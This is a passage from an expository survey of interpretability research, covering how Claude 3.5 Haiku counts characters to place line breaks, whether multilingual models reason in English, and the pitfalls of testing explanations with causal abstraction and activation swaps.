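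One boundary head isn't enough to tell how many characters are left on the line, because its output is similar for 5 and for 17. Haiku uses several heads with different rotations, each most sensitive over a different range. The sum of their outputs traces a new curve for the number of characters remaining, and two directions capture 92% of that curve's variation. After finding the first of these heads, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

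### Deciding whether the next word fits

Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions. This lets a straight line separate words that fit from words that don't. On a graph with the remaining space on the horizontal axis and the length of the next word on the vertical axis, "aluminum" is at (8, 9), above the diagonal, so it needs a new line. "Tin" is at (8, 4), below the diagonal, so it fits.

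On real text, a flat boundary of this kind separated positions that needed a newline from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.91. This means a random newline position scored higher than a random non-newline position 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong word.

In the "aluminum" example, a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary feed into a feature that predicts a line break. This feature makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Haiku has therefore selected a word and used its length before writing it. This is a clear case of the weak reading, although the plan covers only the next word.

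### Changing the count and misleading the model

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's main directions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but not elsewhere. In a more precise test, they took the "aluminum" prompt, subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered whether Haiku broke the line, and so did changing the estimate of the remaining characters.

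The researchers then used the mechanism to look for inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in files that list changes to code, they attend to the marker "@@", after which a line of code may begin. The marker should therefore disrupt the count if it appears in ordinary prose. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed.

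The researchers also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Haiku originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79, and the newline usually remained its top prediction. A few pairs, most of them related to code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", lowered that probability sharply. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. Knowing only that the model counts characters would not have been enough to predict these differences between pairs.

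These tests cover all four kinds of evidence, which is rare, but the most detailed ones used a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles long words that take more than one token.

### The same curve in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the study directly. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of newlines correctly and Pythia-410m 63.8%, but GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7% despite being larger than Pythia-410m. Training data therefore seems to matter more than size. In the models that did well, three directions usually captured at least 94% of the variation between counts. The count was never easiest to read in either of the first two layers, whereas in Haiku it is already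 clear there. T-Tech did not test whether the models use the curve.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing three directions from the fifth layer greatly increased errors, while removing three random ones had little effect. The researchers then trained the model only to bring its curve closer to an ideal helix, without giving it the correct newline positions. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

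Their other results show that the shape of the curve is only part of the explanation. Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Ordinary training on newlines reduced the error to 4.6 but hardly changed how well the activations fit a helix. Much of the improvement must therefore come from changes elsewhere in the activations.

The comparison between count and width also appears in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a sentence is left when a prompt asks for a set number of words. The same heads compare lengths and positions when a prompt contains several random strings of equal length. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of two long strings with activations from shorter ones, the model predicted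 that the next string would end at roughly the shorter length. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found simple curves in how three small models represent table columns and the depth of nested brackets. They found no coherent curve for the size of numbers in ordinary text, although probes could partly decode the size.

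### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first described the count with features from a trained dictionary, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Ten features track the count, each active over its own range of character counts. At the word "called", for example, one feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for roughly 45 to 65 are both active, and their relative strengths locate a point between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

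The descriptions in terms of features and in terms of the curve are about equally accurate, but the feature description is much longer. It treats a boundary head as a table with one weight for every pairing of a count feature and a width feature, so ten of each would require 100 weights per head. The curve description needs only one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the longer description a "complexity tax". Similarly, a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 is much longer than the rule for addition, but its length doesn't mean that addition is complicated.

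This matters for the strong reading because when an explanation runs to hundreds of features, the mechanism may be beyond human description, or features may be the wrong vocabulary for it, and we can't tell which from the length alone. However, a better vocabulary doesn't simplify everything. The counting step was still the most complicated mechanism in the study after the researchers found the curve, and they could describe the choice of "aluminum" only through features.

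Researchers also disagree about whether separate features or the curve is the more basic description. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for separate features. In two models that turn each text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 reappeared in all five larger dictionaries they trained. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, one set of features gives the most economical description. One assumption is that features occur in every combination, which is false for character counts because a line can't be 20 and 120 characters long at once. Features that reappear across dictionaries could also still be parts of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found similar count features in dictionaries of three sizes, all dividing up the same curve.

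Finding the simpler vocabulary is the harder problem. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching, without features, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Features then helped them look for the right ones, but dozens of these features seemed to be vaguely about newlines. Their roles became clear only on artificial texts where the researchers knew every count, and researchers can make such texts only for quantities they have already thought of.

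In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried to find curves without first naming the quantity each curve represents. They showed that in Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoders spread a curve over many overlapping features, so someone inspecting one feature at a time may miss the shape or invent a meaning for it. They then grouped features by which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. This recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing. Even when it works, a person has to recognise what a group represents.

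## Whether a multilingual model thinks in one language

Nobody expects a model to store a character count in English. Word meanings are a different matter, because a model that reads a question in French and answers in French could still work out the answer in English words along the way. The training data make this plausible. English made up 89.7% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 models and Chinese only 0.13%, according to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*

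If the intermediate steps are unwritten English words, the model still reasons in a human language, so the middle reading fails and only the weak one holds.

Researchers have defended three positions. The first is that models work in English, converting a French prompt into an English-like form, finding the answer in that form and translating it back into French in the last layers. The second is that they work in concepts shared by all their languages but specific to none. The third is that they do both, at different layers. A fourth possibility is that a model could have separate machinery for each language. Few researchers now defend this view, but it is the one that the experiments below test most directly.

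### What each position predicts

Suppose a prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), so the answer should be "grand". Researchers can try two swaps inside the model. In a concept swap, they replace the activity that represents "small" with activity for "hot", taken from an English prompt. In a language swap, they replace the activity that marks the text as French with activity that marks text as Chinese.

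| Position | After the concept swap | After the language swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model works in English | "froid" (cold), because the English material already has the right format | "大" (big), because only the final translation changes |
| The model works in shared concepts | "froid", whichever language the "hot" material came from | "大", because the meaning has no language attached |
| Both, at different layers | "froid" at layers that hold the meaning, but possibly just a shift towards English at others | "大" only at certain layers, with English easier to switch to than Chinese |
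| Separate machinery for each language | Nonsense, or "cold" in English | Nonsense, because the meaning is stored in a French format |

The first two positions, that the model thinks in English or in shared concepts, predict nearly the same results. Successful swaps are evidence against separate machinery for each language, but they don't rule out English, because translating everything into English would also give all languages a common format. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about the format itself, such as whether it resembles English more than other languages.

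### English words in the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues looked for that resemblance with the logit lens. They gave Llama 2 four examples of French words with Chinese translations and then a fifth word, such as "fleur" (flower), to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the lens gives each word one probability. In the largest, 80-layer model, the lens showed almost random tokens up to layer 40. From layer 41 to 70, "flower" was more probable than the Chinese "花", which became more probable only in the last ten layers.

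Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers hold concepts "biased toward English", not English words. People often cite their result as proof of a stronger claim, that models think in English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, went further and argued that models reason in an English-centred way. They had four models generate sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens's output. For Mandarin, where shared spellings can't inflate the figure, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English. Nouns and verbs generally appeared in English far more often than words like "the" and "and".

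In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues changed the activations using steering vectors, which are directions added to an activation to push the output towards a topic. They computed vectors for 72 target words, such as "animal", from sentences in each of five languages. They then added the vectors while the model continued a prompt, and counted a success if the target word appeared in coherent text. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the languages shared the format equally, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

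This is better evidence than the lens gives, because it involves the model's behaviour. But models are trained on far more English than other languages, so the result may only mean that English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share.

### Why the lens is weak evidence

The logit lens turns any activation into a ranked list of tokens from the vocabulary, so it can't return "no language" or "the idea of largeness".

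The lens can show an English word first even when the activation contains nothing specific to English. Suppose activations have three numbers, for largeness, Englishness and Frenchness. The unembedding vector is (0.9, 0.4, 0) for "large" and (0.7, 0, 0.7) for "grand". The activation (10, 0, 0) represents only largeness. It gives "large" a score of 9 and "grand" a score of 7, which makes "large" 88% probable if these are the only two words. If a later layer adds 5 to the Frenchness, "grand" scores 10.5 and overtakes "large". The lens appears to show a translation from English into French, although the Englishness was zero throughout.

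Wendler and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in Llama 2, because heavy exposure to English has placed English tokens closer to the concepts. They also found that, until layer 70, the activations aligned with the token vectors only about a fifth as closely as the token vectors typically align with each other. The lens therefore misses much of what an activation contains, including information that later layers may use.

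The vocabulary adds its own bias. Many English words are single tokens, while the same words in other languages are often split into fragments. When Wendler and colleagues translated their word list, 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and only 13% of the Russian ones were single tokens. The detour through English also seemed weaker where a language had its own tokens. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose in the lens at least as early as that of English.

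Newer work shows that the language a lens returns can depend on the texts used to fit it. Some lenses, including the tuned lens, use corrections learned from a collection of texts. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one of these, the Jacobian lens, separately on English and Chinese texts. It applied both versions to the same activation in Qwen3.5-9B, taken from a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. The English version returned "London" and the Chinese version returned "伦敦" (London).

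Across 80 prompts and four layers, the two versions of the lens disagreed on the top token 51 to 80% of the time in Qwen and 64 to 100% of the time in Ministral-3-8B. When He and colleagues refitted the Ministral lens on different texts in the same language, the top token differed only 1 to 10% of the time. But the two versions often relied on the same information. At the Qwen layer in the London example, the same component of the unembedding contributed most to both top scores on 75% of prompts. A lens can therefore recover the right meaning even when the language of its top token depends on the texts used to fit it.

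The plain logit lens needs no fitting, so it doesn't have this problem. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with the tuned lens and a third method on the same activations. The third method models each language's activations as a cloud of points and determines which cloud a new activation falls in. The logit lens showed much more English than either of the others, and the three methods often identified different languages as dominant.

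The other methods have biases too. A tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to favour the language of the answer. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The cloud method learns from activations labelled by the language of the text, so it may favour the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known right answer to check these methods against.

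Still, the lens results partly reflect the models themselves, because the same tool finds different amounts of English in different models. Bayazit and colleagues found a strong English signal in Llama 2 and weaker ones in Aya-23 and Apertus, which are more multilingual. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens and found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers of CAT-Thinking, a model adapted to reason in Japanese, and many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3. Training evidently affects which words are closest to a model's internal concepts, but the model doesn't necessarily compute with those words.

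### Swapping the concept and the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the concepts without a lens. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Then they copied the activation at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

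When the researchers copied an activation from layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. With an activation from about layer 12 to layer 16, it answered "limone", Italian for "lemon", so the copied activation changed the language but not the concept. With one from a later layer, it answered "libro", Italian for "book". The researchers could also change only the concept. When they replaced the activations at the word to be translated, the model answered "book" in Chinese.

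These swaps still allow for concepts that are tied to a language. The model might represent "book in German" and have a separate method for translating from German into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" across prompts with five different input languages. If each activation is the sum of a concept and a language, then for k languages

average = concept + (language₁ + language₂ + … + languageₖ) / k.

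Averaging a concept's activations across languages made the correct Chinese word more likely than using an activation from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such benefit. This suggests that averaging across languages preserves the concept and blends only the language parts. If the two couldn't be separated, the model should translate the average poorly. The result held in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

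The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, so the average contained no English prompts. This is good evidence for a common format, and averaging seems to remove noise from it. It also makes noise a more plausible explanation for Schut and colleagues' steering result.

The averaging result doesn't fully rule out English, because five words that the model had internally translated into "book" would also average well. A better test would use distinct meanings that English covers with one word. French has "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, while English uses "know" for both. If the middle layers held only the English word, they would lose the difference. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts and note that they did not study language-specific ones, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

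### "The opposite of small" in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues ran the worked example's two swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, as they had for addition, to trace how the model completes "the opposite of small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs separate the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to (small) and the output language.

The researchers could change the word, the operation and the language separately. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in that language. Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

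For the synonym swap, Lindsey and colleagues set the new features to six times their normal activity. The answer changed at about four times in all three languages, which is still unnaturally strong. One important step also acts through attention, which the graphs don't explain. The account is therefore incomplete, but separate machinery for each language would not have produced these answers.

English still has a special role. The features for "large" connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. A lens shows what the model would write if it stopped early, so this default would explain why English words appear even in a model whose concepts are shared across languages.

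### How much the languages share

Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual in this example, 20 were active in all three prompts. To see whether this was typical, they compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small at both ends of the network. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model.

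The overlap percentages don't directly measure shared meaning. Jermyn and Gurnee later found, in *Features & In-context learning*, that the overlap grows with the length of the text. This may be because longer texts give more features a chance to become active by accident in both versions. The overlap between translations is still informative, because it was higher than the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used as a baseline.

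Models seem to share features across languages even when their training data isn't mostly English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on data that was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English had shared features in the middle layers and language-specific ones in the early and late layers. The exceptions were prepositions and words like "the", which stayed largely language-specific. This fits Schut and colleagues' finding that such words rarely appear in English in the logit lens.

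Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, studied individual neurons in 20 models, using six languages including English, Chinese, Thai and Swahili. They counted a neuron, meaning one row or column of a weight matrix, as related to a language if setting it to zero clearly changed the model's output on text in that language. Neurons related to all six languages made up roughly 0.3% of the total, as did the neurons they called exclusive to a language. Removing either group badly damaged the models' predictions, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

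Within a model family, newer versions had more neurons shared across languages relative to neurons exclusive to one, and this ratio had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on multilingual tests. The average damage from disabling a shared neuron also tended to grow relative to the damage from disabling an exclusive one. Chen and colleagues interpret these changes as the emergence of abstract thought.

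That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. A neuron that matters for every language might do something basic, such as keeping activations at the right scale. The damage test also measured how well models predict ordinary text, not how well they reason. The label "exclusive" is loose too, because the study's definition counts a neuron that matters for five of the six languages as exclusive to each of the five. The study shows that models rely on some of the same parts for different languages, but the swapping experiments are better evidence that those parts carry meaning.

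### English first, then the content

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) provides the most direct support for the third position. Qian and Scherrer found sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in the other, and copied the activation at the last position of the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied in an activation from a good run on an unrelated sentence. If both copies have the same effect, the effect can't depend on what the sentence means.

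In Gemma 3 4B, copying activations from layer 16 of a run that translated into English switched most outputs to English, and activations from a run on an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The content of the source text had an effect one layer later. This was clearest in a four-option reading test, where the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly in one language but not in another, and copied activations from the first language into the second. Accuracy was 22% with activations from layer 16 and 71% with activations from layer 17. With activations from an unrelated question, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

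Switching to a particular language other than English was less reliable and worked mostly around layers 22 to 24. It succeeded in up to 44% of cases between Khmer and Chinese but only 12% between Norwegian and Swedish. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, although the changes were more gradual in Llama.

The English signal works without any information about the sentence, so it behaves more like a setting for the output, which Qian and Scherrer call a default. If the model were composing its answer in English words, the English and the content should appear together. However, the successful runs that showed this early switch all had English as the target, so it may show only that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for most other languages. The runs also changed only one position, and the content could take a more English-like form at others.

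The order of the steps isn't universal either. Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 determines the output language before the concept, even when the language is Italian. They evaluated only the next token, whereas Qian and Scherrer evaluated whole translations, during which a model can keep attending to the requested language in the prompt. Dumas and colleagues also mention that Fierro and colleagues, who studied factual questions, found that the concept is determined before the language.

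The evidence suggests that multilingual models use concepts shared across languages, with a bias towards English, more than it suggests that they silently translate into English. The bias is probably strongest in models trained mostly on English, and it affects how easily a model puts a concept into words. Most of the detailed experiments used single words or short answers, so they don't establish which format a model uses for a long argument.

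### Shared concepts and the strong reading

A concept that French, Chinese and English prompts all activate belongs to none of the three languages, which supports the middle reading. If anything, it counts against the strong reading, because researchers recognised the feature for "small" through the word that every language they tested has for it, and the model turns the concept into those words.

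Dumas and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B could define a concept from activations averaged across several languages. They inserted the averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition, then scored the model's definitions by their similarity to real dictionary entries. These definitions scored about as well as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, and sometimes slightly better. The concepts are not in any one language, but they can be usefully described in several.

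A concept that no language can express would never appear in these experiments' data, because they used words with known translations and were designed to find what the translations have in common. Such a concept could exist in the parts of an activation that the logit lens misses. But those parts also hold ordinary information, such as the context and the language of the answer, so the fact that the lens misses something is not evidence that words can't describe it.

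## Testing an explanation by swapping internal states

The swaps in the multilingual experiments tested fairly loose predictions, for example that an answer would change its meaning but keep its language. Some explanations are much more specific and describe a whole algorithm, with named intermediate results, that the network supposedly runs. To test such an explanation, researchers write out the algorithm, make the same change in the algorithm and in the network, and compare the outputs. The number helix is one explanation that could be tested this way.

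If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Each variable in the algorithm then corresponds to some part of the network, and changing either has the same effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that this idea covers many of the field's methods, including activation patching and sparse autoencoders. The paper points out that researchers can already read every weight and activation exactly, but that it is hard to find a simpler description that is true of the network and not just plausible.

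### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a small network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the right answer. Someone claims that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The correct answers don't support this claim over alternatives, because a network that computed b + c first would give the same answers.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a test for such claims that uses a swap called an interchange intervention. On the input (1, 2, 3), the claimed algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 9 and outputs 15. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) again but replace S with the 9 from the other run, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

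Suppose the claim is that a particular neuron holds S. The experimenter records its activation on (4, 5, 6), then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) with the recorded activation swapped in. If the claim is right, the output should be 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that the neuron holds the complete sum. If the neuron held only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

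One successful swap doesn't show that the neuron holds S, because the output would also be 12 if it held b + c (1 + 5 + 6 = 12). Using (4, 5, 7) as the other input separates the two claims, since the output would still be 12 if the neuron held S but 13 if it held b + c. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Even the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 allow 100 million ordered pairs, so researchers test a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate such samples that stays statistically valid no matter when the researcher stops testing.

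Interchange accuracy can reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the right answer on all four of its possible inputs. The algorithm it is compared with has two intermediate variables, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so its interchange accuracy is 81.25%. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the solutions such networks find as good but unsystematic, which may matter when the networks receive unfamiliar inputs.

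A score also needs a baseline. When the answer is yes or no, many swaps shouldn't change it, and a swap that has no effect counts as a success in those cases. If half the swaps should change the answer, swaps with no effect would still score 50%.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests an explanation by making swaps that should not change the network's behaviour if the explanation is correct. If the network computes S first, then (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) put it in the same intermediate state, because S is 3 in both. Moving the activation for S from one run to the other should therefore leave the output unchanged. An explanation implies many such swaps, and the method makes them at random and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, designed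 it to quantify how well an explanation accounts for a behaviour. Redwood used it to study how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model checks whether parentheses match.

Vague explanations score well on this test. An explanation that includes only the claim that the output depends on all three numbers allows almost no replacements, so there are few chances to find it wrong. The score is informative only alongside a measure of how much the explanation rules out.

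### Searching for the variable

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c. For (1, 2, 3) they hold 6 and 0, and for (4, 5, 6) they hold 15 and 3. Swapping either neuron alone would change both S and c. The experimenter can instead take the sum of the two neurons from the second input and keep their difference from the first. The sum becomes 18 and the difference stays at 6, so the neurons now hold 12 and 6, which are the right values for S = 9 and c = 3.

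Geometrically, this means rotating the axes of activation space by 45 degrees, swapping one of the new coordinates and rotating back. In a real model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns it. The method tries swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to make them agree more often. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, training changes only the alignment between the network and the algorithm, leaving both fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca, using a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

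This makes the test practical for large models, but it also biases the test toward confirming the claim, because the search is trained to find swaps that reproduce the claimed algorithm's answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is less exposed to this bias because they fitted it to GPT-J's activations before checking its effect on the answers.

### A proof that any algorithm can pass

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction restricts the search to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it may use any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

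- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce identical activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

The theorem covers the swaps researchers normally use, in which the values come from real inputs. Its assumptions are fairly mild. For example, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer before training, if we ignore numerical rounding.

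The adding network shows why the proof works. Because no two inputs produce the same activations, a sufficiently powerful map can work out a, b and c from any layer. It can then compute a + b, label the result S and store it next to a copy of the three numbers. After the swap, S is 9 but the copy still contains 1, 2 and 3. This combination never occurs in a normal run, because 1 + 2 isn't 9, so the map can translate it back into any activation, including one that makes the network output 12. The network passes the test whether or not it adds a and b, because the map can do the addition itself.

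Passing the test then no longer rules anything out. This is a serious problem, especially for the middle and strong readings, because a researcher with an unrestricted map could "find" a familiar human algorithm even in a model that worked with concepts no person has.

### Untrained models that pass

Proving that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real networks. Some of these networks can't do the task and therefore don't meet their fifth assumption.

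In the main language task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The claimed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Swapping that variable's value between two texts should switch the predicted name.

The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task in training. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% for models of every size before any training, when their weights were random. An untrained model has no method for working out who received the mango, so these scores must come from the map. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it.

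The test texts were new, but they used names that also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, though it still worked perfectly on the trained one. This suggests that the map had partly memorised how the untrained model represents particular names, whereas the trained model represents the giver's position in a way that carries over to new names.

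A smaller experiment showed that the choice of map also affects where a variable seems to be. A three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the variables for whether each pair matched were easy to swap in the early layers but much harder to swap in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The information was still in the third layer in another form, though a researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network had finished using it by then.

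Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only simple maps may miss variables that a network stores in a complicated way, but if they allow complicated maps, they can appear to find variables that the network doesn't have. There is no agreed principle for choosing between the two kinds of map.

### Several explanations for one network

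Even with simple maps, competing explanations may pass the same test. Suppose the middle layer of an adding network holds three numbers, a, b and T = b + c, and the network outputs a + T without using the separate copy of b. Swapping T between runs confirms that the network adds b and c first.

But we can also describe the layer with the coordinates S = a + b, b and c, where c is T − b. For (1, 2, 3), these are 3, 2 and 3. If we replace S with 9 and convert back to the original coordinates, a becomes 9 − 2 = 7 and T stays at 5, so the network outputs 12, as the claim about a + b predicts. The swap gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, although no part of the network adds a and b. The change of coordinates is linear but isn't a rotation, and no rotation would make the false claim pass the test in this network.

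Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched systematically for competing explanations. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that one circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the causal test on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

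Some of these alternatives are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups alignments that lead to the same interpretation, since two researchers who find the same algorithm in different coordinates barely disagree. Other alternatives conflict. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically equivalent to "q and (p or r)". One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r" as intermediate results, and the other computes "p or r". With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on the same networks.

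Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, so it is unclear how many rival explanations would fit a large language model. More neurons provide more ways to align an algorithm with the network, but a richer task also gives researchers more predictions to test.

### The patching illusion

A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem an interpretability illusion.

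Suppose a layer turns an input x into the three numbers x, x and 0. The network outputs the first number plus twice the third. It ignores the second number, and the third is always 0, so the output is x. The layer holds 3, 3 and 0 for an input of 3, and 5, 5 and 0 for an input of 5.

Suppose we take the run on 3 and swap in the sum of the second and third numbers from the run on 5, while keeping the difference between them. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 3, so the layer holds 3, 4 and 1. The output is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, even though the first number, which the network normally relies on, still holds 3. The swap took the new value of x from the second number, which the network ignores, and changed the output through the third, which is normally dormant. To the experimenter, the sum could seem to be where the network stores x.

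Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a swap can involve directions that later layers ignore without being misleading. In the example, changing the input from 3 to 5 changes both copies of x, so an accurate description of how the layer represents x includes the ignored copy. Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply, and the disagreement is mainly about what should count as a faithful explanation.

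The reply is right that ignored directions alone don't prove an illusion, but it doesn't justify the swap in the example, because the third number is always 0 in normal use. A better criterion is whether the network uses the same route when nobody intervenes, but this is much harder to check in a large model.

### A carry variable that the model may not use

In late 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* that the problem occurs in a case that matters for the addition research. Linear maps can join two unrelated directions in a model, one that distinguishes between inputs and one that changes the output, and make them look like a single variable. The researchers call this a parasite feature. Unlike in the patching illusion, both directions can be active in normal use.

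In their clearest example, the researchers tested a deliberately absurd rule. In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender, but they trained a map on Pythia-1B as if masculine subjects took "is" and feminine subjects took "are". Swapping in the supposed variable from a sentence about a woman made a plural verb more likely in a sentence about a man, as the rule predicted. The model doesn't follow this rule, but it has a direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that affects the verb, and the map connected them.

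Sutter and colleagues then looked at the "carry the one" variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which rotations had failed to locate in the MIB benchmark. If the model has such a variable, moving "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, adding a linear adjustment to two coordinates, and the swap gave the predicted answer with high accuracy.

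Three further checks suggest that this wasn't a real discovery. When the researchers erased the two coordinates, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Moving activations around the plane of these coordinates showed that the direction separating carries from non-carries was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by 10. The corresponding directions lined up for a variable the model does use, which is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Finally, the same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy, although no sensible addition algorithm would add, for example, 7 when it carries.

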